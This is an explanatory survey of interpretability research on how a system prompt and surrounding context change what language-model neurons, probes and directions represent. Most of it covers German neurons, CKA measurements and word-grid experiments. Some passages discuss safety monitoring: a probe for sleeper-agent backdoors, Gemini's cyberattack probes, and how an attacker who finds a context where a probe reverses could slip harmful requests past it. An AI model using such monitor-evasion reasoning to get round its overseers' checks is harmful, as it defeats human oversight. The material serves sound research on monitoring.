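# Explaining language-model components whose behavior depends on context outside the probed input

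## Components, probed inputs and the context around them

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Interpretability is the field of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside such a network. Researchers usually study one part of the model at a time. They run the model on a chosen set of inputs, watch how the part responds and describe what it seems to do. For example, they might conclude that a neuron responds to dates, or that a pattern of activity separates true statements from false ones.

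Models in use process much more text than the inputs a researcher chooses to test. They usually receive a system prompt, which contains instructions placed before the user's text that set the model's role, rules or format. They may also receive a long conversation or many retrieved documents. The same component can behave differently in that context. In 2021, researchers studying BERT, an early language model from Google, found neurons that seemed to represent one concept in one set of sentences and a different concept in another. Versions of this problem have since appeared in most of the field's methods.

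A component is any part of a model that an explanation is about. The probed input is the part of the input that the researcher varies or inspects, and the context is everything else the model has processed. If someone tests how a neuron responds to the sentence "Paris is in Spain" in the middle of a chat, that sentence is the probed input, and the system prompt and earlier turns are context. The researcher sets this boundary for the experiment, and nothing in the model marks it, because the model receives one unbroken sequence.

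### How context reaches a component

Nearly all large language models today are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a series of additions, in which each layer adds something to the vector at each token's position. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After any layer, it equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far.

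Attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one, takes a weighted mix of their streams, and adds a transformed version of the mix to the stream at the current position. Neurons are in the other half of the layer, the feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream at its own position and passes it through a nonlinear function. The result, the neuron's activation, scales a fixed vector that is added back to the stream.

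The system prompt affects a neuron only through attention heads, which mix information from earlier text into the residual stream, the neuron's input. An instruction two thousand tokens back can therefore change a neuron's activation even when the current token stays the same. It can also change the attention weights in the next layer.

Explanations also cover less tangible components. A direction is a vector in the model's activation space that researchers think represents a concept. A sparse feature is one item from a large set learned by a sparse autoencoder, a small auxiliary network that rewrites activations as sums of a few such items. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that researchers think carries out a task.

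### Reading activations and interfering with them

A linear probe is the simplest way to read a property out of a model. Researchers record the activation vector h at some layer for a few hundred labeled examples, then fit a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is positive for one class and negative for the other. Logistic regression chooses w and b to fit the labels as well as possible. The difference-of-means method instead subtracts one class's average activation from the other's and scores new cases by how far they lie along the resulting direction. Tsatsos (2026) points out in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that only movement along w changes the score. A change of context that shifts activations at right angles to w therefore has no effect on a probe, while a shift along w moves every score at once. A frozen probe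 is fitted once and then applied unchanged in new contexts.

AUROC, the standard measure for such scores, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is guessing, and 0 means that every positive case scores below every negative one. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes a test on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared in the prompt. A difference-of-means direction, built from little more than the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered yes and answered no, identified the triggered cases with an AUROC above 0.99.

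A good probe shows that information is present in the activations, but not whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers intervene on the activations. Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero or an average to see what the model loses. Patching replaces it with its value from a run on another input. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which patching a single feed-forward output from one run into another changes the model's answer from "Italy" to "France".

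Both interventions depend on the choice of comparison text. If an ablation uses an average over a thousand prompts that differ only in their names, that average still contains whatever the prompts have in common. The ablation removes information about the names but keeps the influence of the shared wording, so the result describes the component's role given that wording.

### What a method does with the context

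A component's response is a function a(x, c) of the probed input x and the context c. An explanation usually mentions only x, as in "this neuron is active when x is a date." It therefore implies that a(x, c) is roughly the same function of x in every context. The scope of an explanation is the set of contexts in which someone has tested it and found that it holds. If an explanation was fitted in one context and tested in no other, its scope contains only that context, however general its wording.

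Every method handles c in some way, if only implicitly. The easiest way is to hold c fixed, either by using one prompt template throughout or by explaining a single prompt. Barez and colleagues describe Circuit Tracer, which explains a single prompt by drawing a graph of how sparse features influence one another on it. The tool freezes the attention patterns at their values for that prompt. Because context enters through attention, the graph can be accurate for its prompt without showing what would happen under a different instruction.

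Another option is to average over c. Researchers looking for the circuit behind a task typically score each component on many examples and average the scores, which reduces the noise from any single example. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that averaging over something means treating it as noise that needs no explanation. Their main example is the random seed used in training, and they complain that researchers often make this choice without noticing. The same applies to averaging over context. If a component does one thing under half of the instructions and the opposite under the other half, the average doesn't describe its behavior under either set.

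The remaining option is to model c by including it in the explanation. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) does this by keeping the current token fixed as " the", halfway through the model's window, and varying the surrounding text. The method estimates how much each possible word in that text contributes to each first-layer neuron through the slowly decaying attention heads. Setting a threshold on those contributions identified at least a hundred neurons that respond to the surrounding text, mostly to its recognizable high-level properties.

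Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, compare averaging over context with modeling it. Their prompts state which links exist in a tiny network (A to B, B to C, A to C), and an instruction tells the model which of these facts to read. An edit to early activations makes the model read a different fact while the written prompt stays the same. For each prompt, the researchers built two linear maps, one with the edit and one without, that predict how a later attention head responds when an earlier one changes. They then changed a fact at the earlier head and compared predictions. Using the map for the current condition instead of the average of the two maps cut the squared error by 53.6% in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5.0% in Qwen3-14B on the same task. It would be hard to guess in advance which of these models a new one will resemble.

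### How an explanation fails in a new context

Suppose x is either 0 or 1, and a component's activation equals x in context A. A researcher adopts the rule "x is 1 whenever the activation exceeds 0.5" and applies it in context B. The table shows possible results there if both values of x are equally common.

| In context B the component | Activation at x = 0 | Activation at x = 1 | Rule is right | AUROC |
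|---|---|---|---|---|
| behaves as in A | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1.0 |
| goes silent | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| shifts by a constant | 2 | 3 | 50% | 1.0 |
| reverses | 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.0 |

A component that goes silent has the same accuracy as one whose output shifts by a constant, and only the AUROC distinguishes the two. The shifted component still ranks the cases perfectly, so a new threshold restores its accuracy. No threshold helps if the component is silent, and the information must be found elsewhere in the model, if the model has it at all.

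Reversal is the extreme form of a change in meaning, and some probes for true statements have come close to it. Milder forms are probably more common. A component may start tracking another property, y, that has little to do with x in the new context. Its AUROC for x then falls to about 0.5, as it would if the component were inactive, even though it is as active as before. Or the component may have tracked y all along, and x and y happened to coincide in the fitting data. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on separate prompts that sound harmful but are benign. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of these, which suggests that they had partly learned the appearance of harm.

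Fitting a fresh probe in the new context can show whether a signal was lost or changed. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) reports this check for probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Under distribution shift, where later inputs differ from those used for fitting, probes fitted on other tasks separated right answers from wrong ones poorly, while probes fitted and tested on the same data did well. The activations still contained the information, but its relation to correctness had changed.

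A direction's effect on the output also depends on context. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds the direction that best promotes a given concept in one context, then tests it in another. In early layers, the transferred direction achieved on average less than a tenth of the alignment of the best direction for the new context.

### A detector that is right nine times in ten

Reversal is easy to miss in ordinary test scores. Suppose harmful and harmless requests are equally common, and let x be 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one. Suppose also that a unit's activation equals x in context A and 1 − x in context B. A rule fitted in A, "flag the request when the activation is 1", is right 100% of the time in A and 0% of the time in B.

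If 90% of the test data come from A, the rule scores 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 0% = 90%, and the AUROC over the pooled data is also 0.90. A decent detector whose errors were spread evenly across contexts could get the same numbers, so they don't reveal that this one is wrong every time in context B. If the data are split equally between the contexts, the average activation is 0.5 for both harmful and harmless requests. The unit then appears unrelated to harm, although anyone who knew the context could read x from it without error.

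The obvious repair is to give the rule the context as well. Write a for the activation and let c be 0 in context A and 1 in context B. A linear rule flags a request when w₁a + w₂c + b is above zero, and it has four cases to get right:

- a = 0, c = 0, harmless: b ≤ 0
- a = 1, c = 0, harmful: w₁ + b > 0
- a = 0, c = 1, harmful: w₂ + b > 0
- a = 1, c = 1, harmless: w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0

Adding the two harmful cases gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and adding the two harmless ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, so no weights satisfy both. This happens because x is the exclusive-or of a and c (it is 1 exactly when they differ), and no straight line separates an exclusive-or. The best linear rule gets three of the four cases right. That raises the score on the 90/10 mixture to 95%, but the rule is right only half the time inside context B. Adding an interaction term solves the problem, since x = a + c − 2ac. Using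 a separate rule for each context also works, but it requires knowing which context the model is in.

A real probe reads thousands of activations, which may contain both a direction for x and a direction for the exclusive-or of x and c. The two are indistinguishable in training data from context A alone. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a study of a small artificial network, suggests one reason why probes often still work in other contexts. In that network, reading out the exclusive-or took much larger weights than reading out the plain property. Probe training usually penalizes large weights, so it tends to favor the plain property. This tendency was found in a toy model, so it doesn't guarantee that any particular probe will work.

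### Monitors in use

Companies now rely on such probes outside the laboratory. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This work informed the monitors now running on the company's Gemini models. Probes are attractive because they are cheaper than checking every conversation with a second, comparably capable language model, which could double the cost of running the first. A probe instead reuses activations that the model has already computed. If the probe's score exceeds a preset threshold, it can trigger a safeguard.

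If a probe's threshold is fixed, a constant shift in its scores on long conversations can cause errors even when the AUROC on those conversations looks excellent. If the scores rise, harmless users set off alarms, and if they fall, attacks pass. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs generalized poorly to long ones. They improved this with new probe designs and more varied training data, but their techniques did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

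A 90% score can mean very little against those attackers. The score holds only if one request in ten comes from context B, a share the researcher chose for the test set. In use, the people sending the requests control that share, so someone who discovers context B can send every harmful request from there, and the detector will miss them all.

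## How surrounding text and instructions change what components do

The detector that reverses in context B is a made-up example that keeps the arithmetic simple. Real components are messier, but some neurons do function only when the surrounding text is of the right kind. One of the clearest cases involves a neuron that responds to German.

### A neuron for German

Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023), in *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, studied Pythia 70M, one of the smallest in a family of openly released models. To find neurons that distinguish German from English, they used European Parliament proceedings in both languages. For each neuron, they collected 10,000 activations on German and 10,000 on English, fitted a logistic regression to 16,000 of them and tested it on the other 4,000. Because its only input is a single activation, such a probe can learn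 little more than a threshold. The best neuron, number 669 in layer 3, reached an F1 score of 0.97. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cases flagged as German that are German) and recall (the share of German cases that are flagged).

To test whether the model uses the information this neuron carries, the researchers fixed the neuron's activation at its average on English text and ran the model on German text. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, rose by more than 10%, a large effect for one neuron out of roughly 12,000.

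The neuron can affect the output in two ways. Its direct effect comes from what it adds to the residual stream, which the model's last step turns into a score for each possible next token. Its indirect effect comes from how that addition changes what later neurons and attention heads do. To measure the direct effect, Quirke and colleagues ablated the neuron but held every later component at its activation from the normal run, so that none could react to the ablation. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later components their activations from the ablated run. Both effects were large. The direct effect raises the scores of common German tokens and hardly changes those of common English ones.

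### Later neurons that work only in German

The German neuron's indirect effect works through neurons in later layers. Some of these respond to token sequences that are common in German and promote the token that usually comes next, but only when the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call these sequences contextual n-grams. They collected 189 examples, each three tokens long, and tested each in isolation by placing it after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent German tokens, so the preceding text was meaningless but still recognizably German. In the fully trained model, ablating the German neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences, and the increase came through the indirect effect.

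Suppose a researcher who doesn't know this tests one of the later neurons on the same three tokens in the middle of English text. The German neuron is off, so the later neuron stays inactive, and the researcher concludes that it has nothing to do with this sequence. Ablating the later neuron would seem to confirm this, because removing an inactive neuron changes nothing. Ablating the German neuron wouldn't reveal the mistake either, because the procedure replaces its activation with the English average, which is about what it had on English text anyway. The three negative results would appear to support one another, but the conclusion would be wrong for German text.

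The study doesn't show how common this arrangement is, because the researchers selected sequences that exhibited it. They searched for places where ablating the German neuron did a lot of damage by the indirect route, then kept the sequences that the intact model predicted well. They acknowledge that this is cherry-picking and make no claim about German n-grams in general. The experiment establishes that such circuits exist and that a test in the wrong language would miss them.

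This case also shows that a neuron can have a good probe score before the model depends on it much. Pythia's developers saved copies of the model throughout training, so Quirke and colleagues could follow the neuron over time. Its F1 had reached 0.9 by the 13th of these checkpoints, yet ablating it at the 20th raised the loss on German by only 0.4%. By then the model could predict the German sequences without the neuron's help. It came to depend on the neuron slowly over the rest of training. At some point in training, 229 neurons in the model separated German from English with an F1 of at least 0.85, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect.

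It is unclear why the dependence forms, since the model's predictions of these sequences barely improved as it formed. The researchers speculate that it reduces false alarms. A model has to recognize far more sequences than it has neurons, so neurons must each help detect multiple sequences, and requiring the text to be German would stop some of them from responding to unrelated English.

### "Return" in Go code

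The search method came from Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), who studied seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*. They averaged each neuron's activation over a whole passage and tested whether the average identified the passage's language, programming language or source. They found neurons that identified French, US patent documents and particular programming languages, mostly in the middle layers.

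One neuron in the sixth layer of the billion-parameter model activates on the word "return" in Go code, but not in the many other programming languages that use the same keyword. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the neuron disambiguates the word by marking which language's "return" it is. Here the probed input is a single word, and the context is everything that identifies the language. A description that mentions only the word would be wrong for every language except Go.

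The boundaries of these contexts differ slightly from the ones a person would draw. Many of the code neurons stop responding inside comments, even though comments are part of the program. The French neuron responds to French names in otherwise non-French text. Both behaviors make sense for a model predicting the next token, but a researcher who sorted the test passages by file type or language would count them as errors.

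Single neurons of this kind seem to matter less in larger models. Setting one to zero raised the loss on French by 8% in the 70-million-parameter model and by 0.2% in the largest, which has about 40 times as many neurons. Larger models may depend on context just as much but use more neurons to represent it, in which case zeroing one at a time would understate the effect of context.

### Finding context-sensitive neurons from the weights

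Both of those studies had to run a model over a large body of text and could only find neurons for contexts that the text contained. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* mostly avoids this by working from the weights of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model.

The obstacle is that attention weights must add up to one. A head gives each earlier token a raw score and then divides it by the sum of all the scores, so no token's influence can be worked out without knowing the rest of the text. But some heads in the first layer spread their attention widely and pay little regard to which tokens they find. For those heads the sum barely changes from one text to another. It is enough to measure it once, on an ordinary "calibration text", and treat it as a constant. The influence of the surrounding text on neuron j then becomes a simple sum over positions:

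influence on neuron j ≈ Σᵢ pᵢ · cⱼ(xᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight that the heads give to position i, and cⱼ(xᵢ) is the contribution of the token at that position, computed from the model's weights and the measured constants. Listing the tokens with the largest contributions shows what kind of text the neuron responds to. For neuron 704, the top positive tokens include "colour", "whilst", "Labour" and "BBC", and the top negative tokens include "color", "gotten" and "Texas". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It was not active anywhere in the calibration text, so searching the activations on that text would have missed it.

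On 1,000 web pages, the estimated influence had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true influence and left about 14% of the variance unexplained. The method does worse on unusual prose. The Bible has an abnormal density of common function words, and the method consistently underestimates how strongly biblical text drives a neuron for religious writing. This happens because the method uses constants measured on calibration text, which hold best for texts that resemble it. The method also covers only the first layer and doesn't extend easily to models that encode a token's position by rotating vectors, as Pythia and most recent models do.

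### Seventeen models under twenty system prompts

The contexts discussed so far were kinds of text, but a system prompt tells the model what to do, and the text that follows may look the same whatever the prompt was. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) measured how much such instructions change activations in 17 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model the same 100 general questions under each of 20 system prompts and with no system prompt.

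To compare activations they used centered kernel alignment, or CKA. Take one question and one layer. Let X be a table with a row for each token and a column for each dimension of the activation vector, recorded without a system prompt, and let Y be the same table recorded with one. Subtract from each column its average, and then compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. There is an easier way to read this. XXᵀ lists how similar each token's activation is to every other token's, and YYᵀ does the same with the prompt in place. CKA is the cosine between these two lists. It equals 1 if the pattern of similarities is the same in both conditions, and it falls toward 0 as the patterns diverge.

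Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its CKA, averaged over the 100 questions, was below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is about 16 standard deviations below the average from noise alone. The next table gives the share of changed layers for each kind of instruction, averaged over the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

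| Kind of instruction | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | Be a Shakespearean actor and speak in iambic pentameter | 50.3% |
| Format | Answer only in bullet points | 44.5% |
| Domain | Be a physics professor at MIT | 26.2% |
| Safety | Refuse requests about violence or hacking | 7.3% |
| Minimal | Be a helpful assistant | 4.9% |

Prompt length doesn't explain the ranking, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average than the persona prompts. The Shakespearean actor persona changed 61% of layers and the kindergarten teacher persona 36%, which suggests that the change grows with the distance from the model's usual way of writing. Averaged over all the prompts, the share of layers changed ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. Model size alone doesn't predict this share, which was 20% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model and 64% in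 the 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

The persona and format figures are the useful ones for explaining components, because an explanation fitted without a system prompt may also have to hold when a system prompt makes half the layers represent the same question differently.

### What the similarity measure misses

Usama and Chang trained a classifier to tell from the activations which kind of prompt was present. It was right at least 85% of the time at every layer, compared with 21% for guessing. From this and the low figure for safety, they infer that models register safety instructions without acting on them deeply, but the measurements don't support that conclusion.

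Part of the problem is mathematical. Usama and Chang prove that when a prompt changes the activations by a small amount E, CKA drops in proportion to the square of E. Suppose a persona prompt lowers a layer's CKA to 0.90, and this drop of 0.10 counts as a change. A change of the same kind but half the size would lower CKA by only about 0.025, to 0.975, and the layer would count as unchanged. Usama and Chang present this insensitivity as a form of robustness, which is fair if the aim is to find large rearrangements, but it is a poor basis for saying that small ones don't matter.

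CKA misses some changes, however large they are. Suppose the prompt adds the same vector to the activation of every token in the question. Subtracting the column averages removes that vector completely, so CKA is exactly 1, even though every score from a linear probe on the same layer could change. Usama and Chang cite earlier work which found that a single direction in activation space controls whether a model refuses a request, and they suggest that safety instructions act along it. If those instructions shift every token by a similar amount in that direction, their measure would largely discard the change.

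The questions also matter. They covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and following instructions. An instruction to refuse requests about hacking has little bearing on ordinary questions like these, so one would expect only small changes even if it worked perfectly. Testing its effect would require requests about hacking.

To check that the changed layers affect behavior, the researchers restored the no-prompt activations in the five most changed layers, then in the five least changed. Restoring the most changed layers altered the output more in 16 of the 17 models. However, they ran this test on ten programming questions and scored it by how much of the output looked like code, so it applies to prompts that alter the form of an answer and doesn't measure refusal. Models with more changed layers also gave more varied answers across the 20 prompts, with a rank correlation of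 0.76. Because this correlation compares models, it doesn't show whether the safety prompts had weak effects within any one model.

One of the four prompts in the safety group told the model that it had no restrictions. Its layer-by-layer effect on CKA correlated at 0.997 with that of the three restrictive prompts, and Usama and Chang take this to mean that opposite instructions use the same pathways. It may only mean that they change the same layers by similar amounts. The drop in CKA depends on the square of the change, so equal changes in opposite directions lower CKA by about the same amount.

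These limits apply to any component in a layer that passes the CKA check. Rotating all the activations together also leaves CKA at 1, but a frozen probe would then read along the wrong direction. A layer's CKA can also fall well below 0.95 because of changes at right angles to a particular probe's direction, even though that probe would still work as before. Only testing the probe under the prompt in question can show whether it still works.

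### Words on a grid

Context can also change how the representations of words relate to one another. The simplest experiments use plain nouns. Similarly, representations of whether a statement is factual can reverse during a conversation.

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They generated a sequence of words by taking a random walk, moving at each step to a word directly above, below or beside the last one. They then gave the sequence to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the grid. The model had to continue the walk by predicting any neighbor of the current word.

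For each word, the researchers averaged the activations at its recent occurrences. They then plotted these averages along their top two principal components, the directions in which the averages varied most. As the walk grew longer, the plot came to look like the grid. In a similar test with words arranged in a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their ordinary meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring.

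To put a number on this, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σᵢⱼ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbors on the grid and 0 otherwise. Low energy means neighbors have similar activations. The energy reached its minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve quickly. Park and colleagues took this as a sign that the model first works out the structure and then uses it to predict.

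### Does the model use the new arrangement?

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (Arditi, 2026) gives a simpler explanation. An induction circuit is a well-known mechanism for repeating patterns. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. The circuit needs two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each token to the next position, and induction heads use that information to find which token followed the current one earlier. On a random walk, that token is always a valid next move, so the model can predict well without inferring the grid.

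Ablation supports this. The intact model put about 90% of its probability on valid moves. Removing the 32 strongest induction heads reduced this to about 40%, removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced it to about 30%, and removing 32 random heads reduced it to about 85%. The grid still appeared in the plot without the induction heads, but not without the previous-token heads.

That suggests the grid comes from previous-token heads, which mix each word's activation with that of the word before it. On a random walk, the previous word is always a neighbor. Arditi imitated this by adding to each of 16 random vectors the average of its neighbors, and one round of mixing produced the grid. Random vectors with many dimensions are almost perpendicular, so any two start with a cosine near 0. After mixing, the vectors for two adjacent words in the middle of the grid each contain a quarter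 of the other's original vector, and their cosine rises to about 0.4. For diagonal pairs in the middle it is about 0.1, and for words far apart it stays near 0. On this view, the grid is a byproduct of the mixing. But Arditi points out that this doesn't explain why the grid appears only late in the text, since previous-token heads work from the first words.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that the model does both. They alternated between parts of a walk on a grid and parts of a walk on a ring, using the same words for each. With equal amounts of each, both shapes were visible in the activations, in separate sets of directions. They also patched the final activation from a grid run into a ring run. In late layers, this moved the prediction almost entirely to the grid and even promoted moves that never appeared in the ring run.

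This last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the patched activation came from a run that had seen long stretches of the grid, and a copying circuit in that run could already have computed the valid moves. The study also measured a normalized version of the Dirichlet energy, which should fall as the new structure forms, but it went from 0.785 in short contexts to 0.828 ± 0.076 in long ones. The steering experiments are stronger evidence. Adding five times the average difference between grid and ring activations to a ring run moved its predictions 45% of the way to the grid, and random vectors of the same length did almost nothing. So the activations contain something that separates the two graphs and affects the output, though it could still be a summary of the copied transitions rather than a map.

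Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found the same reorganization in four other models and tested whether the models could use it. They compared two cases that differed only in an instruction and a few formatting tokens. When the walk was in the model's own partly written reply, the model continued it reliably. When the walk was in the user's message and the model had to name the next word in its answer, performance dropped sharply, although the representations during the walk were at least as well organized as in the first case.

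Lepori and colleagues also followed the walk with examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two places below it on the grid. The models reached about 40% accuracy on the four-by-four grid. Some exceeded 75% when given every word's coordinates in plain text, so the rule itself was not too difficult. The words' activations reflected the grid less well in the examples than during the walk. The grid arrangement seems specific to the stretch of text that produced it, so finding it there doesn't show that it will persist when the same words appear later.

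The effect of context also depends on the type of task. In *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked the path that activations in Gemma-2-27B take from token to token and measured the angle between successive steps. On walks over a grid, longer contexts made the path straighter, and straighter paths went along with better predictions. On question-and-answer prompts, adding examples did not consistently straighten the path, and the straightening that did occur did not correlate with accuracy. A measurement that seems to be a general sign of learning from context on one type of prompt may therefore be uninformative on another.

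### Redefining the week

Unlike the nouns on a grid, days of the week already have an order, which models represent roughly as a ring, with Sunday next to Monday. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days in a scrambled ring and gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs of days that were neighbors in it. The top two principal components of the model's representations still showed the ordinary week, while the third and fourth showed the scrambled ring. With enough examples, the model nonetheless followed the new order in its predictions. A researcher who plotted only the top two components would have concluded that the examples had changed nothing.

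David and Fomin (2026), in *Context Is King*, report a seemingly opposite result. They stated a rule without giving examples, listing the days in a scrambled order and saying that the normal order didn't apply. Then they asked a question or made a neutral remark about a day and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt. They computed the rank correlation between the distance separating each pair of days in activation space and the number of steps between them in each order. If the new order begins "Wednesday, Monday", those two days are one step apart under the rule and two steps apart in the ordinary week. In a Gemma model with 31 billion parameters, the correlation averaged 0.87 with the stated order and −0.03 with the natural one. Results were similar for months and clock hours.

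When the rule described the seven days as a family tree, the ring disappeared and days at the same depth of the tree grouped together. This happened in both the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model.

Much of the disagreement with Park and colleagues probably arises because the two teams read activations at different tokens. Park and colleagues averaged activations at the day words, while David and Fomin read them at the end of the prompt. When David and Fomin also checked the day word in the same sentence, they found the ordinary weekday order, which the stated order replaced only by the end of the sentence. Both orders can thus exist a few tokens apart in one prompt, and a probe for weekday order would give different results depending on which token it read.

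David and Fomin also tested whether the model uses these activations. They asked it which day follows a given day, and replaced that day's activation with another day's activation from the same context. When they put Thursday's activation where the prompt said Monday, the large Gemma model answered Friday under the ordinary week, and the day after Thursday in the scrambled order under the scrambled rule. The answers followed this pattern in every trial under both rules, where chance would be one in seven. A random vector of the same size changed the answer no more often than chance. The patched activation supplies the identity of the day, and the context determines which day comes next. David and Fomin note that this doesn't show that the model reads its answer off the ring-shaped arrangement. There is some reason to doubt that it does so freely, because it often failed to name the day several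 steps ahead unless it could write out the steps one at a time.

Smaller models behaved differently. A Qwen model with 9 billion parameters kept the natural ring despite the rule. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, whose base version Park and colleagues had studied, had a correlation of only 0.08 with the stated order and formed no usable arrangement. The studies therefore differ in three ways: whether the model was given examples or a rule, whether it was measured at the day word or at the end of the prompt, and whether it was small or large. Separating these effects would take an experiment that changes one factor at a time.

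## Describing neurons and sparse features from collected text

In the experiments with grids and weekdays, the researchers knew which structure to look for, but nobody knows in advance what most components respond to. Researchers usually find out by collecting the texts that activate a component most and looking for what those texts have in common.

A researcher runs a large collection of text through the model and records the activation of one unit (a neuron, direction or sparse feature) at every token. The researcher then selects the ten or twenty passages on which the unit was most active. A person or a second language model reads these passages and writes a short description, such as "mentions of coffee". To score the description, researchers commonly give it to another model, which predicts how active the unit will be on other passages. The score is the correlation between the predicted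 and real activations.

Models now write most of the descriptions, because there are too many units for people to inspect. *DECODE* (2026), a study of how automated descriptions fail, reports that sparse autoencoders typically have 16,384 to 262,144 features.

This procedure observes the unit only in contexts that the corpus contains. If the corpus consists of web pages, none of its passages begin with a system prompt, so the description can't cover how the unit behaves when there is one.

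### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how much the choice of corpus can matter. They ran 624,712 sentences from four sources through BERT:

- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 items from a random sample of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

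For each sentence, they recorded the final layer's activation at the special token that BERT places at the start of its input, and treated each of the activation's 768 dimensions as a neuron. Researchers often use this activation as a summary of the whole sentence.

The sentences that most activated neuron 221 followed a different pattern in each of three datasets, and each pattern looks convincing to someone who hasn't seen the others. In the Quora questions, they asked what a song meant, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In the question-answering passages, they began with dates and reported events, including the ramming of a German bomber in 1940 and talks about a football stadium in 2006. In the novels, they described characters handling objects, for example taking a walkie-talkie out of a coat.

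To find out how common this was, the team prepared sets of ten sentences. Each set held the top ten for a randomly chosen neuron, the top ten for a random direction in the activation space, or ten sentences drawn at random. For each set, two annotators judged whether the sentences shared a pattern and which of them showed it. The annotators knew which source the sentences came from but not how the set had been chosen.

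Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the 25 neuron sets, 82% of the 33 random-direction sets and 14% of the 29 random sets. This suggests that chance alone rarely produced the patterns in the top sentences. But the patterns seldom carried over from one source to another. Across the four sources, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

In BERT, the sentences that most strongly activated random directions looked as meaningful as those for individual neurons, even though there is no reason to think BERT uses a random direction to represent anything. A clear pattern in a unit's top texts is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that unit to represent a concept.

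### Why the patterns changed

One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that the sources occupy different regions of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify a sentence's source with high accuracy. The sentences farthest along a given direction therefore come from a different region in each source, and they may have nothing in common except how far along they are.

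Pooling the sources wouldn't necessarily help. The researchers compared each neuron's top ten activations between pairs of sources, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the other 62%, all ten sentences from one source activated the neuron more strongly than any from the other. A pooled top ten would then come entirely from one source and miss the pattern in the other.

This explains why patterns differ between sources but not why there are patterns at all. The team attributes the patterns themselves to local similarity. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences at the far end of any direction are likely to include close neighbors, which will resemble one another whatever the direction means. To test this, the researchers compared the distances among the top sentences with each one's distances to its nearest neighbors. The overlap, scored from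 0 to 1, averaged 0.026 for sets with a pattern and 0.010 for sets without one. The difference is statistically clear, but both scores are so low that it is hard to accept the team's conclusion that the patterns arise primarily from local similarity.

The third explanation is that people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

The most unusual 1% of Quora questions also filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. However, the effect persisted when the researchers removed the most unusual 10%.

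BERT does seem to have some directions that keep their meaning across sources. The researchers divided each source's sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single source, and for 1.9% of pairs in all four sources. If the sources were unrelated, the expected share would be about 0.5%, the product of the four single-source rates. But the words with the most neurons showing a consistent trend across sources were mainly common ones like "can" and "is", so descriptions based on them would be dull.

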